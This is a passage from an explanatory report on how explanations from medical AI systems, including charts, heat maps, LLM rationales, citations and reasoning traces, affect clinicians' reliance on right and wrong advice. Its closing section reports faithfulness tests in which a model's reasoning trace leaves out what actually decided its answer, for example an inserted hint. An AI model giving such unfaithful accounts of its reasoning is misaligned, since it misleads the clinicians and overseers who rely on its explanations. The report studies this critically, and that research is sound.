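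An attribution can therefore help a medic catch an error only if something in it conflicts with what she knows or can find out. If the chart attributes the model's output to low blood pressure but she can feel a strong pulse at the patient's wrist, she has a reason to check the cuff.

### Heat maps and similar patients

On an X-ray or a scan, the inputs are pixels, and there are too many to chart with a bar for each. The software instead colours the image, most strongly over the regions that most affected the output. This heat map does not explain what the highlighted regions mean. A red patch at the base of a lung could fit either pneumonia or fluid, and it may look the same whether or not the model has classified the image correctly.

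*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the additional gain with the heat map was not statistically significant.

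An example-based explanation shows past cases instead of inputs. For the man above, the screen might bring up the 20 past casualties whose readings were closest to his and show that eight of them died. The medic can then judge whether those people resemble him, which her clinical training prepares her to do. But the software can compare only the data it holds, so it may treat a casualty who spent three hours under a collapsed wall as a close match for a man wounded five minutes ago.

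Some systems show prototypes, which are typical cases of each category. Prototypes describe the model in general rather than the reasons for a particular patient's result, and this difference seems to affect clinicians' decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 radiology experiment by Prinster and colleagues. Radiologists who saw explanations based on features of the particular image became more accurate, and more receptive to the advice, than those who saw general explanations based on prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware that the explanations had affected their behaviour.

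### Experiments before 2025

The early experiments gave clinicians some deliberately wrong advice to test whether an explanation would keep them from following it. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with it. The researchers simulated the model and made its top recommendation wrong in four of the 12. They scored every choice from 0 to 1 using ratings from five experienced specialists.

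The recommendation came with one of four things:

- no explanation;
- a placebo, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes;
- a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four parts of the patient's history;
- a set of prescribing rules written by specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for a patient who can't sleep.

Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it, although the simulated model alone would have scored 0.667. These averages combine right and wrong recommendations, but the scores for each type of explanation show a difference between the two.

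| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 with no advice, 0.298 with wrong advice and no explanation, and 0.262 with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation. The last score was significantly lower than the first, but the study did not show a reliable difference between the last two. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice harms decisions and that these explanations did not prevent the harm. It only suggests that feature-based explanations made decisions worse, although people often cite the 0.262 as proof that they did.

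Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea more fairly, because their explanations showed the model's fault. They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to see AI predictions with or without explanatory heat maps. Each clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused breathing failure in nine written cases. Some of the models were deliberately biased.

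*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* reports that clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps added, while biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Anyone who understood the highlighting had reason to discard the prediction, but clinicians as a group did no better with the heat maps than without them.

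Intensive care is closer to triage, since doctors there choose treatments for unstable patients and often disagree about them. In Nagendran and colleagues' *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs in 16 cases. They saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had given, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple list of important features. The AI suggestion changed prescriptions significantly, and adding the features didn't increase its influence. Doctors who said the explanations were useful were no more likely to be influenced by them.

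### Four responses to sepsis advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best account of what clinicians do with an explanation, because the researchers recorded clinicians thinking aloud. They gave 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system four real cases each of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians had to decide whether to start, increase, reduce or leave unchanged intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

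The advice came from a replica of the AI Clinician, a well-known model built from hospital records. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends the one of 25 dose combinations that it estimates will most improve survival for patients in that state. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when its advice differed from what clinicians had most often done. Nobody knows which choice was right, so they measured agreement instead of accuracy.

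Each clinician made the first decision without AI, then saw a text recommendation for the second patient. For the third, a SHAP chart accompanied the text. For the fourth, a chart ranked five possible treatments by the model's score and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each.

Clinicians rated usefulness 0.83 points higher on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and rated the AI's contribution to their confidence 1.08 points higher. But their choices matched both parts of the advice about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. The ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity, because everyone saw the versions in the same order. With only 24 decisions per version, the study could also have missed a moderate change in behaviour.

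The recordings showed four ways of responding to the advice:

- *Ignore* (seven clinicians). The advice never changed what they did. One had already settled on fluids because the patient was young, had a healthy heart and had lost a lot of fluid.
- *Negotiate* (12 clinicians). They took some parts of the advice and left others. In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI, they agreed with it about fluids or about vasopressors but not both. Others adopted a suggested dose, or gave fluids first and held the vasopressor back for a couple of hours.
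- *Consider* (three clinicians). They followed the whole recommendation or rejected it all. They followed it in three of nine decisions, mainly when they felt unsure.
- *Rely* (two clinicians). They accepted at least part of the advice every time, often because they saw it as grounded in objective data.

The negotiators rated the advice much more useful than the others did, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 2.8. Their reliance is hard to measure with RAIR and RSR, which are defined as if a clinician either switches to the AI's answer or doesn't. A medic might accept a system's advice to apply a tourniquet but reject its advice to evacuate the patient first. Partial acceptance can also produce a combination of treatments that neither the clinician nor the model would have proposed alone, with unknown effects.

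The SHAP chart explained why the model had put a patient in one of the 750 states, but not why that state called for one treatment over another. One clinician rejected the advice because they couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors. It is usually wise to reject advice when its explanation makes no sense, but this chart wasn't explaining the choice of treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues had also compared several ways of producing the chart and found that SHAP, paired with one type of classifier, gave the most clinically sensible results. It is natural for a designer to choose that version, but it may conceal a fault, because a chart can look sensible without being faithful to the model.

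Eleven of the 24 said they would next collect more evidence at the bedside. One would have raised the patient's legs, used ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help, and let the result settle the disagreement with the AI. The model had no access to that evidence, and the explanation included no suggestion to look for it.

### What studies from 2025 and 2026 added

Newer studies have confirmed under more realistic conditions that advice changes decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), doctors assessed simulated patients and then received safe or unsafe dosing advice. They changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Their initial doses varied widely even though they had the same information, but the study found no significant link between how unusual a doctor's initial dose was and how easily the doctor was misled.

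Clinicians can also reject wrong AI recommendations without reading the explanations. *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions* reports on a 2025 study in which British clinicians decided whether to move patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They often disregarded wrong recommendations but seldom used the explanations. A hospital should therefore check how many clinicians open its explanation screen before crediting the screen with helping them resist errors.

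Nurses do much of the world's triage but seldom take part in these experiments. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study of 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, which were correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right.

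The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). They rated their trust in wrong advice about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense that it was wrong even when they accepted it. They made the right choice in 942 of 1,428 decisions (66%). Rejecting everything would have scored 52% and accepting everything 48%, so they did distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. The study was a small pilot, nobody verified the participants' credentials, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. They also did not compare explained advice with unexplained advice, so the results can't show whether better reasons would have helped.

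The most encouraging recent result comes from sleep medicine. Kraft and colleagues asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in recordings of brain activity and other signals. The scorers worked alone, with an AI that only marked the events, or with a transparent version of it. For each event, the transparent version also showed which signals had contributed most in the surrounding minute, the model's confidence, and its decision threshold. Scorers received the AI's help either from the start or afterwards, to check their own work.

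When scorers used the transparent version as a later check, their median performance in identifying events was about 30% better than with the unexplained version. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. But the check took extra time, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. The test also favoured the AI somewhat, because the main comparison used the same clinical standard that the developers had trained it on. The transparent version showed confidence and threshold together with the attributions, so it is impossible to tell which of them produced the gain.

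Another 2025 study, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision*, found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with an explanation in clinical terms than with a SHAP chart or the result alone. However, such an explanation could also make wrong advice more convincing.

Other details on a screen can be persuasive in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment in which explanations raised adherence with no detectable difference between right and wrong advice, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When these conclusions agreed, people followed the combined advice more often, although the researchers had set it to be right 75% of the time in both cases. When the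 conclusions disagreed, people didn't change their behaviour. A triage screen that shows agreement between a casualty's vital signs and a drone's camera could have the same effect, so its designers should first establish that agreement predicts accuracy.

The wider evidence is mixed, as two reviews show. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 found benefits and 22 reported extra mental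 effort or overreliance with some formats, so at least seven found both.

Strong and colleagues' count looks more favourable, but they counted easier interpretation as a benefit, as well as diagnostic accuracy, while Jackson and colleagues' 13 studies all measured performance. A buyer who cares about patients should give more weight to those 13 studies. Even this evidence comes mostly from conditions unlike a disaster scene, since only three of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies concerned triage or risk assessment, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

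The newer studies are consistent with the older warning about wrong advice, but they suggest that relying too little on advice is also a danger. In Küper and colleagues' 2023 study, dermatologists rejected most of the good advice they received, while the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the bad advice. An explanation that suits one of these groups could lead the other to make worse decisions.

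### Clinical experience and reliance

Experience has some effect on such differences. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues had 15 years of experience on average, and those with more experience relied on the AI less. Those more inclined to trust technology in general relied on it more, partly because this raised their trust in the system. Küper and colleagues conclude that designers should help less experienced, trusting users to spot errors and encourage experienced doctors to reconsider their first answers.

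Jackson and colleagues found mixed results in the wider evidence. Of ten studies of how clinicians acted on AI advice, five found that experts followed it less often than non-experts and five found no clear relationship. The 2023 prescribing study also found no link between experience and the AI's influence. AI assistance improved both groups' performance about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Experts may have less to gain because they make fewer mistakes for the AI to correct.

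Two studies in the review found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. This is probably the most useful effect of experience, since an expert may recognise that a recommendation doesn't fit the patient even when the explanation sounds plausible. But expertise also makes some people dismissive. Five of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants, particularly the more experienced ones, treated their own practice as the standard for judging the AI. A clinician who does this will reject the AI's errors, but also its correct advice when she is mistaken.

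Explanations don't have a consistent effect on experts or non-experts. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. Yet in one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain, but non-experts did not. These results may be compatible, because a novice can learn from an explanation of good advice but needs more knowledge to see what is wrong with an explanation of doubtful advice.

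Familiarity with AI doesn't replace clinical experience. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The extremely familiar group was also more confident and less accurate. Clinicians rated their own familiarity, so the ratings may partly reflect general overconfidence.

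Years in practice are too crude a measure of relevant experience when testing a triage system. A nurse with 20 years in an emergency department may never have seen a blast injury, while a young combat medic may have treated dozens. A tester should record how often each participant has dealt with the kind of casualty in the scenario and report results separately for people with and without that experience.

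### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in their participants. Persuasion alone might have helped the dermatologists, who ignored most good advice, but it would do little for clinicians who already follow most of it. Choudhury and colleagues' participants rejected 112 correct recommendations and 374 wrong ones, so more persuasion could have corrected at most 112 decisions and introduced up to 374 errors. The same explanation could therefore succeed in one study and fail in the other.

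The AI's error rate matters just as much. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, reported a benefit from explanations, but participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more willing to agree would count as an improvement. By contrast, 52% of the advice in Choudhury and colleagues' study was wrong, an error rate no hospital should tolerate in a working system.

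The figures from Jacobs and colleagues show how the error rate of the advice can reverse a result. Compared with no explanation, the feature-based explanation raised the score by 0.003 when the advice was right and lowered it by 0.036 when the advice was wrong. A third of the advice in the experiment was wrong, so the explanation reduced the average score from 0.362 to 0.352. It would have raised the average if fewer than about 8% of the recommendations, or one in 13, had been wrong. These differences are too small and uncertain to serve as estimates for any real system, but the same calculation applies to every system. A tester should use the error rate expected in actual use, or report results for right and wrong advice separately so that buyers can calculate the overall effect at a different rate.

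The studies also differ in whether the explanation exposed the error. A feature-based explanation can leave the error hidden, because it lists what counted towards a drug and may not mention a good reason to avoid it. One of Jacobs and colleagues' wrong recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, which makes the drug a poor choice. The specialists' prescribing rules covered reasons for and against drugs, and clinicians who saw them scored highest of the four groups when the advice was wrong, at 0.327. The lead could be due to chance, but it is consistent with explanations working by giving people something to check.

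In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the error was visible, but the heat maps didn't help. The clinicians may not have looked at the maps, may not have understood them, or may have found a plausible reason for the highlighted region; the published results don't show which. The sleep scorers had an easier task because they could see the signals the AI pointed to and had already made their own assessment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites earlier research suggesting that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation.

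An explanation that reveals a fault in a model helps only if the clinician notices the fault, knows enough to recognize it as one, and has time to act on it. If any of these conditions is not met, a study will find no effect, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model.

### The case for explanations

The null results could be due more to the particular explanations tested than to the idea of explaining. Many of the experiments used a bar chart or heat map that was not designed for the decision at hand. Sivaraman and colleagues' chart explained the wrong step of the model's calculation. When researchers fitted the explanation to the task, as Kraft and colleagues did for the sleep scorers, performance improved. Jackson and colleagues report that explanations of the individual case have also done better than general ones in studies that compared them. They found two studies in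 which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, and others in which explanations of wrong advice lowered trust in the AI, as they should.

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as safer suggests that explanations can also expose faults before anyone uses a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes another model, which predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables. Inspection showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction may have been accurate in the hospital that supplied the records, but it would fail wherever priests visited more patients or fewer. A programmer might accept the variable because it improves the score, but any nurse on the ward would know why it predicted death. Clinicians should therefore help inspect models before use, with hours to study the attributions and the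 power to have a model changed.

Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations generated after a prediction help developers find faults, but reject them as a basis for users' trust. They argue that if a simpler model reproduced the original exactly, the original would not have been a black box and nobody would need the simpler one. If it doesn't, it must misrepresent the original somewhere, and the user can't tell where. They would rather have qualified experts test the system's predictions against real outcomes and certify the results.

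The argument against explanations is strong when they only encourage clinicians to trust the model, but weaker when they point to evidence clinicians can check. For example, an attribution chart that overstates the role of blood pressure can still prompt a medic to measure it again, and the chart's error doesn't affect the new reading. But the chart can also mislead the medic if the model's mistake involves something the chart omits. Testing can show how often the model is wrong, but not that a blood pressure cuff has slipped on a particular patient.

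On this evidence, a buyer has no reason to pay extra for an attribution chart by default, and some reason to worry about its effect when the advice is wrong. A vendor who claims a benefit should be able to show it in a test that uses clinicians like the buyer's own, includes a realistic share of wrong advice, and compares the chart with the same advice alone. The designs most worth testing connect the model's output to something the clinician can examine. For the man with the low blood pressure reading, two bars of 19 and 11 points are probably less useful than a note that the red category depends on a pressure of 84, taken four minutes ago, and would change to yellow if a repeat reading were normal.

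## Showing a language model's reasoning and sources

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which a medic can read without learning to interpret bar charts or heat maps. It can also cite the guideline behind its advice. Both the reasons and the citation could give her something to check. But a model can produce text that reads like a colleague's reasoning by several different methods, some of which give her much better grounds for believing it than others.

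### Four things a screen can show

Suppose a man's leg has been under a concrete slab for four hours, and a language model advises the medic to start intravenous saline before anyone lifts the slab.

The easiest explanation to add is a rationale written after the answer. The software prompts the model to explain the advice, and the model writes that hours of compression damage muscle and that freeing the leg will release potassium into the blood. This rationale can't have influenced the advice, because the advice already existed. The advice may even have come from a different program, with the language model supplying only the reasons.

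A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, and the trace can affect the advice because each word the model produces depends on the words before it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) write in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the trace's practical purpose is to give the model more room for intermediate computation, which makes its answers more accurate. Users often don't see the full trace. A smaller model may summarize it, or the screen may show only labels such as "planning" and "evaluating", which give a medic nothing to check.

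Some models can also use tools, such as a literature search or a dose calculator. The software around the model can record each search, the passages it returned and the numbers used in each calculation.

| What the medic sees | What she can check | What she must take on faith |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale written after the answer | How long the leg was trapped, and whether the medical claim is true | That the stated reason had anything to do with the advice |
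| Reasoning trace | The same facts, each step, and any option that the text raises and then drops | That the text includes whatever decided the answer |
| Summary of the trace | Only the facts and steps that survive the summary | That the summary left out no doubt or contradiction |
| Record of tools and sources | The passage itself, and the numbers in a calculation | That the search found the right sources and the model applied them properly |

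The record is the most useful to the physician because she can compare it with something outside the model. But as Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, seeing what a tool returned doesn't show her why the model used that tool or why it used it at that moment.

A list of citations may also be a less reliable record of what influenced a model's answer than it appears. In CORA, the dermatology system that Chanda and colleagues built, software retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks, and the model then lists the ones it used. The passages are real and anyone can read them, but the list is the model's own account of which ones influenced its answer.

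Designers can make these differences visible by labeling each item with its origin. *DiagLink* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with labels for the patient's report, the language model's inference, a database of linked medical facts, and a physician's confirmed conclusion. Such labels would let the medic at the slab see that "four hours" came from a bystander and "potassium will rise" from the model.

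### Written rationales for lay people and physicians

Early studies of rationales mostly measured whether they persuaded readers. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov had three experienced doctors read a language model's explanations of how patients' complaints fitted a given diagnosis. The doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often after reading the explanations, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors. For the reasons given earlier, agreement can't show whether the explanations helped.

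*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined right and wrong AI advice separately. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from an image classifier that was right about ten of them. One group saw only the classifier's verdict and its confidence. The others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a paragraph of reasons for the verdict from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V had not produced the verdict and wrote its reasons afterwards.

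| Shown to lay people | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Showing the rationale increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. On these figures, it would give higher average accuracy than showing the verdict alone unless the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time, so a buyer who looked only at average accuracy would choose it. If each extra error did three times as much harm as each extra right answer prevented, showing the rationale would stop being worthwhile once the AI was wrong about 20% of the time. In this experiment, the AI was wrong 17% of the time.

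The misleading paragraphs rarely contained anything made up. In one case, the classifier had misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, but unusual moles can be asymmetrical too. A lay reader sees that the mole seems to fit a true medical rule, but lacks a dermatologist's knowledge of how much asymmetry is too much.

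In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease shown in a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without help and about 21 percentage points more often with the AI. Wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. It may have, but the physicians got so few cases right on their own that wrong suggestions had few right answers to change, so the experiment could hardly have detected much harm. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence for the effect of expertise. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right.

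The rationale gave physicians the smallest gain of the four displays, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the bare verdict, though chance could explain the gap. However, confidence and accuracy were more closely correlated when physicians saw rationales (0.494) than when they worked without AI (0.084). A medic whose confidence follows her accuracy knows better when to call for a second opinion, which has some value even if her own answers don't improve.

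When physicians saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own answer, the share of deferential physicians rose most among those who saw rationales, by 19 percentage points. Final accuracy did not differ with the order, but Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu summarizes the result: "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". In the case of the man under the slab, the beginner could be an emergency physician who has never treated a crushed leg.

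### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation should be safer than a rationale because the reader can open the source. The CORA study tested what happens when physicians check the cited passages. Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own.

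Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The group corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so these changes did more good than harm unless abandoning a right answer does nearly five times as much harm as correcting a wrong one prevents.

The averages don't show the large difference between cases where the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA and cases where the physician thought none did.

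| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think the cited passage is usually about the right disease or drug but lacks the evidence needed to settle the question. For the man under the slab, a passage recommending saline for crush injuries might seem to support giving it before release, even if the passage discusses only what to do afterwards.

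These figures should be read with caution because only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice. In the group of 23, one different decision would move the RSR by more than four percentage points, and the plausible range for the 34.8% figure is 17% to 53%. The physicians also judged for themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, whether the citations supported it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good citations to some answers and bad citations to others. A physician who already doubted her own answer might have been more likely both to find the passage convincing and to switch, in which case the citation would not have caused the switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the sources. Some changes may have come simply from thinking again, since physicians abandoned six of the 23 right answers on questions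 where CORA had agreed with them.

The physicians also had some reason to trust the citations, because CORA was right more often when there was apparent support for its answer. The table covers every case in which either the physician or CORA was right and the other was wrong. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 such cases with apparent support (84%), but in only 50 of the 75 without it (67%). Even in the cases where the physicians saw no support, CORA was right twice as often as they were, and they still rejected most of its correct advice. Copying CORA every time would have given the right answer in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, which is higher than the physicians' average with its help.

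Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own checking. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered accuracy even though the participants had received training in AI literacy. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable when people rely on advice that turns out to be wrong, even if they rely on it sensibly. If people trust a system because it is right 84% of the time, it will still mislead them in some of the other 16% of cases. To demonstrate automation bias, an experimenter therefore has to show that participants gave the advice more weight than its record and the visible evidence justified.

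Physicians outside the study would probably check the passages less, because CORA's users had to rate every one before they could go on. Lack and colleagues cite research on Google's AI-written search summaries in which fewer than 1% of users clicked a link to the source. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's stated trust in an answer even when the citations were random. They suggest testing displays that warn when the search found little, distinguish sources that prove the answer from those that only share its subject, and require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer.

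A more radical option is to show the sources and withhold the answer. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), a radiologist was substantially more accurate with the passages the software had retrieved than without them. On a second set of questions, from another institution's board examinations, the gain was not statistically significant. Results from one radiologist can't settle much, but the approach is appealing because a physician who sees only passages has no answer to defer to and must work out what they imply.

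### Reasoning traces with and without tools

Yan and colleagues compared two kinds of trace. They took 315 cases with medical images from examinations, textbooks and similar sources, and gave them to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI has since superseded. In one version, the model could search the literature, examine parts of an image and use clinical calculators, and its trace showed each step. In the other, the researchers switched those tools off. GPT-4o, an older model, supplied a third answer for each case, without a trace.

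In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma came to an emergency department after an hour of palpitations, with a pulse of 194. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first drug for her heart rhythm. The model with tools also began with adenosine, but its trace then included her asthma, a search for the drug's safety in asthmatic patients, and a citation of a 2015 American guideline on the danger of severe airway narrowing. It then recommended verapamil, which was the reference answer. A physician reading that trace could confirm the asthma with the patient and open the guideline.

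Three American physicians from separate institutions, who didn't know which model had produced which text, judged the two traces and ranked the three answers. They preferred the trace with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84.1%), and in 89.6% of the treatment cases. They could reject both traces, so the other 50 cases may include some in which they preferred neither. They ranked the tool-using model's answer first in 48.9% of cases, the plain reasoning model's in 32.1% and GPT-4o's in 19.0%.

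Yan and colleagues counted physicians as overrelying on a wrong answer if they ranked it first. Physicians overrelied on 23.9% of the tool-using model's wrong answers and 27.4% of the plain model's, a difference that could be due to chance. One answer was ranked first in every case, even when all three were wrong, so a physician who picked the least bad answer would still count as overrelying. No physician treated a patient in the study, and none gave an initial answer before seeing the models' answers. The study therefore measured ranked preference, and its results can't be used to calculate a RAIR or an RSR.

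The physicians may also have preferred the tool-using model because its answers were better. Another language model, acting as judge, marked its answers correct in 34.9% of cases, and the published counts imply about 22% for the same model without tools. The study can't separate the effect of seeing the searches from the effect of the better answers they produced.

Physicians' preference for a trace was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. The tool-using model was wrong in about 205 cases, but physicians rejected its trace in only 50 cases overall, so at least 155 of the 265 traces they preferred led to wrong answers. Rejection was a better signal, since at least 44 of the 50 rejected traces led to wrong answers, compared with 65% of traces overall. Physicians therefore have good reason to distrust advice when they find the trace incoherent, but they should still check the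 answer when they find it convincing.

The reasons for rejection were mostly visible in the text. Twenty-one traces repeated searches or self-criticism without making progress, and the physicians found them slow to read. Fifteen applied a genuine source to the wrong situation. Ten misread the image, and four left a conflict between two tools unresolved, as when a calculator indicated high risk and a guideline recommended caution. The physicians most often preferred a trace because it cited literature or guidelines, which was the main reason in 119 of the 265 cases. The same kind of evidence accompanied most of CORA's harmful reversals.

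### Why one clinic withheld the traces

Physicians might not read a trace at work. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text, at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. Clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. The physicians received the transcript and a summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

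Brodeur and colleagues did not give the physicians AMIE's reasoning traces, largely because the traces were too long to review before seeing patients. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, physicians reported having had no chance to look at even the shorter transcript or summary. Part of the problem was that research staff had to email these files separately from the medical record. But a medic with 40 casualties would have even less time to read them than a physician with appointments.

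Brodeur and colleagues instead studied the traces themselves. After each exchange with a patient, AMIE updated its list of diagnoses, and a second language model extracted the list with a probability for each diagnosis. AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation in much the same way whether or not the final list was right, and it had no association with accuracy. A physician who saw a leading diagnosis rise from 40% to 80% could not have judged from the rise whether AMIE was right, though she might reasonably have thought that the patient's answers were confirming the diagnosis.

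When AMIE ended with the right diagnosis, its list of possible diagnoses was already much more accurate after the first exchange than in unsuccessful conversations. Further questions improved the list in the successful conversations but not in the unsuccessful ones. Brodeur and colleagues compare this lack of improvement to premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis too early and no longer looking for others.

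They conclude that merely giving physicians the traces is unlikely to improve diagnosis, but this is an inference because no physician in the study read one. The analysis was exploratory, and AMIE's full list missed the final diagnosis in only ten of the 98 patients analysed, which leaves few clear failures to study. The finding about confidence is easier to act on. A designer shouldn't display a probability taken from a trace unless tests have shown that diagnoses marked 80% are right about 80% of the time.

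### Whether a trace reports what produced the answer

Nobody can read a language model's reasons directly from its internal calculations, so a test of faithfulness usually changes something and looks for the effect. In one method, a tester records the model's answers to 100 triage cases, then runs the cases again with a hint, an added line stating that a senior surgeon favours a different option. Suppose the model switches to the surgeon's option in 40 cases. If its answers are otherwise stable, the hint caused those changes, and a faithful trace would mention it. If only 12 of the 40 traces mention the surgeon, the other 28 give a different reason for the new answer, and the model scores 30%.

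Testers can also cut the trace short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the missing or altered text, however logical it looked.

Lack and colleagues write that published tests show reasoning traces are not always faithful, citing work by Turpin and colleagues from 2023 and by Anthropic and by Chua and Evans from 2025. Those results establish that a trace can leave out what decided the answer. They do not show how often this would happen in a system that a hospital would buy in late 2026, because companies have replaced the models tested. Newer models may also be harder for outsiders to test. Yan and colleagues used o3 because more recent models did not show users their intermediate steps and tool use.

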